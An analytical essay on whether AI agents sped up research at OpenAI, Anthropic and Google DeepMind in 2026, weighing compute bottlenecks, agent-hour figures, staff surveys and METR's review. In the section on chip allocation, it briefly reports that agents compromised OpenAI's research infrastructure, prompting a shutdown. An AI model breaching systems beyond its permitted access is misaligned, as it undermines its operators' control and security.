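In 2026, research labour began to become plentiful as AI agents took over much of the coding, debugging and monitoring at the leading AI companies. Economists had previously had to guess what would happen if such labour suddenly became plentiful. If compute is the main bottleneck, agents should speed up AI progress only a little unless compute for experiments also starts to grow faster.

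The test is rough because these companies were adding compute while they adopted agents. The agents also run on chips that could have run experiments, so using more agents leaves less compute for experiments.

### More agents and more experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published measurements of its own research in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents worked 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya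 completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) specifies that these are calendar days and that the rise took five months, starting in May. If people work five days a week, the agents worked about eight hours for every human hour in October.

Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents do. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models.

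The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This rise would be expected if a shortage of people to write and debug code had been holding experiments back, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the same period. OpenAI published neither the number of experiments nor their size. Researchers can run more experiments by making each one smaller, and according to Sutskever's 2017 emails, the number mattered much less than the size. As TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out, such figures do not by themselves establish that science is moving faster.

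OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease, and it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time. For example, suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 for coding and debugging and 60 for waiting while experiments run. Agents that code ten times as fast would cut the total to 64 hours, so the project would finish about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would cut it only to 60 hours. A researcher can start other projects during the wait, but those need chips too.

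### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are evidence against the strictest version of the view that compute is the bottleneck, in which extra labour is useless without extra compute. If that were true, nobody should have offered 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents.

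They also allow a rough estimate of what each input is worth. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents are worth 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 times the labour. In the Cobb-Douglas formula from the previous section, with weight α on compute, the answer about compute then means that

0.7^α × 1.67^(1 − α) = 1

which gives an α of about 0.59. That makes compute the main bottleneck, but not by much. The agents would speed up the team's research by 1.67^0.41, or about 1.23 times. An agent-hour would be worth only about a twelfth of a human hour, given eight agent-hours for each human one.

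These numbers are unreliable. They combine the median answers to two hypothetical questions, and a team can work from earlier results for three months, which makes compute look easier to give up than it is. It is also unclear whether "team compute" includes the chips that run the agents. The answers also don't help determine whether a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research, because repeating the calculation with a ρ of −0.4, which does imply a ceiling, gives a speed-up of 1.24 instead of 1.23.

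### Who supplied the ideas

Agents could help most by coming up with better ideas, because a team whose ideas succeed more often needs fewer experiments. There is little evidence of this so far. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said the models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

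This testimony comes from people whose own contribution is in question, and they may remember their part better than the agents' part. But it is consistent with OpenAI's records, in which high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text agents generate. Researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must check before scaling it up. One pre-training researcher thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

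For now, OpenAI's agents mostly help researchers test their own ideas faster. This raises demand for compute because each researcher can have more experiments ready to run.

### Where the chips went in August

A safety incident provided a small natural experiment. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down and then restricted the system it used for reinforcement learning (RL). On 7 August it added restrictions specific to Astra. Over the next week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by about 2%.

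So researchers had other runs ready within days. If ideas worth testing had been very scarce, more of the chips would have stood idle. But these runs had been a lower priority until then, and OpenAI does not report what they achieved. Researchers with a long queue of mediocre experiments would have filled the chips just as quickly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure how much progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, training compute and the use of agents.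 METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

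| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same, across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, from its document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |

METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the internal models make it untenable to believe in a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The public models alone are still consistent with that view.

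The lower estimate for all developers is harder to explain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

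METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this judgement very uncertain. At 80%, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for 0.18. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Agents mostly assisted people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training.

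METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this finding, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also seems to depend on the number of chips Anthropic expects to have. A company whose compute is growing several-fold a year may have no serious shortage, yet its progress may still slow sharply if that growth stops.

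Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other AI developers from using the information to go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

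The outside review was still useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it gave the wrong impression by leaving out how close the estimate was to two.

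### Whether more compute could explain the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that is right, compute may still have contributed to progress, but its contribution did not speed up. Better methods and data must then account for the whole acceleration, so progress from them sped up by a larger percentage than overall progress did.

By the earlier figure, effective compute grew 42-fold a year, 4.2-fold from training compute and tenfold from better methods and data. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be 42^1.9, or about 1,200-fold a year. If training compute still contributed 4.2-fold, methods and data would contribute about 290-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1. If methods and data had originally contributed only threefold a year, their pace would have risen to about 3.1 times its earlier rate. Both results assume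 that the index rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute, and a 290-fold gain in one year is large enough to suggest that the index exaggerates the change.

Outsiders had considered a simpler explanation for the part of the jump they could see, that Anthropic had trained Mythos with more compute than its own trend predicted. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train, about what the long-run trend for the largest models predicts. But Mythos reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models, so it may still have been above Anthropic's own trend. In that case, progress should slow again as compute returns to trend. METR saw Anthropic's training data and rejected this explanation, and the models after Mythos kept up the faster pace.

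METR's statement concerns training compute, so experiment compute may have grown faster. According to the estimates from Anthropic's prospectus, the company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its total compute spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023. If methods improve in proportion to the growth rate of experiment compute, as in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, fivefold growth would improve them about 15% faster than fourfold growth (ln 5 ÷ ln 4 is 1.16). The real effect was probably smaller, because chip prices rose and some of the money paid for agents.

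Compute therefore explains little of the acceleration at Anthropic, if METR's figures are roughly right. This is evidence against the view that labour adds almost nothing unless compute grows faster too. But Anthropic's stock of chips was never fixed, so this is not evidence that the company could have kept up the pace without adding more.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

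We would expect this result if compute were the main bottleneck. Code became easy to produce, but progress stayed on trend except for one improvement, which coincided with an increase in chips. We would also expect it if Google's agents were less useful for research than Anthropic's, and the 88% figure is some evidence that Google's agents still needed a lot of human attention.

On 29 November, The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, based on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the laboratory in place of Demis Hassabis. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This account and the October report could both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if human effort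 moves elsewhere or the remaining problems get harder. The agents may also have improved in the weeks between the two. The October report deserves more weight because it used an index, while the interview gave one executive's impression.

### Faster activity and faster progress

The companies' measures of activity rose much more than their measures of progress.

| Company | Activity | Progress |
|---|---|---|
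| OpenAI | 11 times as much agent time per researcher as in May | 16.4 index points a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier |
| Anthropic | 8 times as many lines of code per engineer | About 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| Google DeepMind | AI writes most production code | No significant change by October |

The two figures for OpenAI cover different periods, the first starting in August 2025 and the second in late 2024. Taken at face value, they imply that progress sped up by about 17%. On the test of predicting OpenAI's own code, progress in its base models sped up about sevenfold. A company's rate of progress can look very different on different tests, so it is unsafe to rank the three companies by these numbers.

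The amount of code written is an especially poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. Agents may write longer code than people would, and they make it worth writing programs that nobody would have bothered with before.

Staff estimates are not much better. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the figure for an earlier model. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had raised a similar doubt about a fourfold figure for Mythos. According to its essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,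 a true fourfold gain would mean that the company would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

The answer to the compute question depends heavily on how much labour the agents actually add. If 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, then by the calculation above, AI made methods and data improve about twice as fast as they otherwise would have. The table shows the speed-up from the economists' formula for different increases in labour, assuming that experiment compute follows its previous trend and that labour and compute are weighted equally.

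| Effective labour | ρ = 0 (no ceiling) | ρ = −0.4 (ceiling of 5.7×) | ρ = −1 (ceiling of 2×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times, from OpenAI's survey | 1.29× | 1.27× | 1.25× |
| 4 times, the figure for Mythos | 2.00× | 1.82× | 1.60× |
| 12 times, from Anthropic's polls | 3.46× | 2.57× | 1.85× |

If labour increased fourfold, a twofold speed-up is consistent with there being no ceiling on the speed-up. A twelvefold increase fits almost equally well if ρ is about −0.8, but the ceiling is then 2.4 and Anthropic has nearly reached it. So if the employees' estimates are right, something other than labour, most likely compute, is holding research back badly. But research may have made good use of the extra labour, and have plenty of room to speed up, if the employees greatly overestimate their gains.

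### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, whose earlier model gave research taste a central role, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

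Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Mowshowitz also points out that the sceptics had been too cautious. METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The evidence for such an early date is still weak. Anthropic removed most of the data that could confirm or refute the speed-up, the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and Google DeepMind found no speed-up. People still supply nearly all the main ideas at OpenAI, though the change between its last two models suggests this could shift quickly.

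A projection from the first doubling also assumes that compute will not soon impose a ceiling on research speed. The two readings of Anthropic's figures give similar results today, but their predictions would soon diverge. If labour grew to 100 times its original level while experiment compute stayed on its old path, research would run ten times as fast if there is no ceiling, but only 2.3 times as fast if ρ is −0.8. If OpenAI's agent hours keep growing at their recent rate, the companies could find out within a year or two which reading is more accurate.
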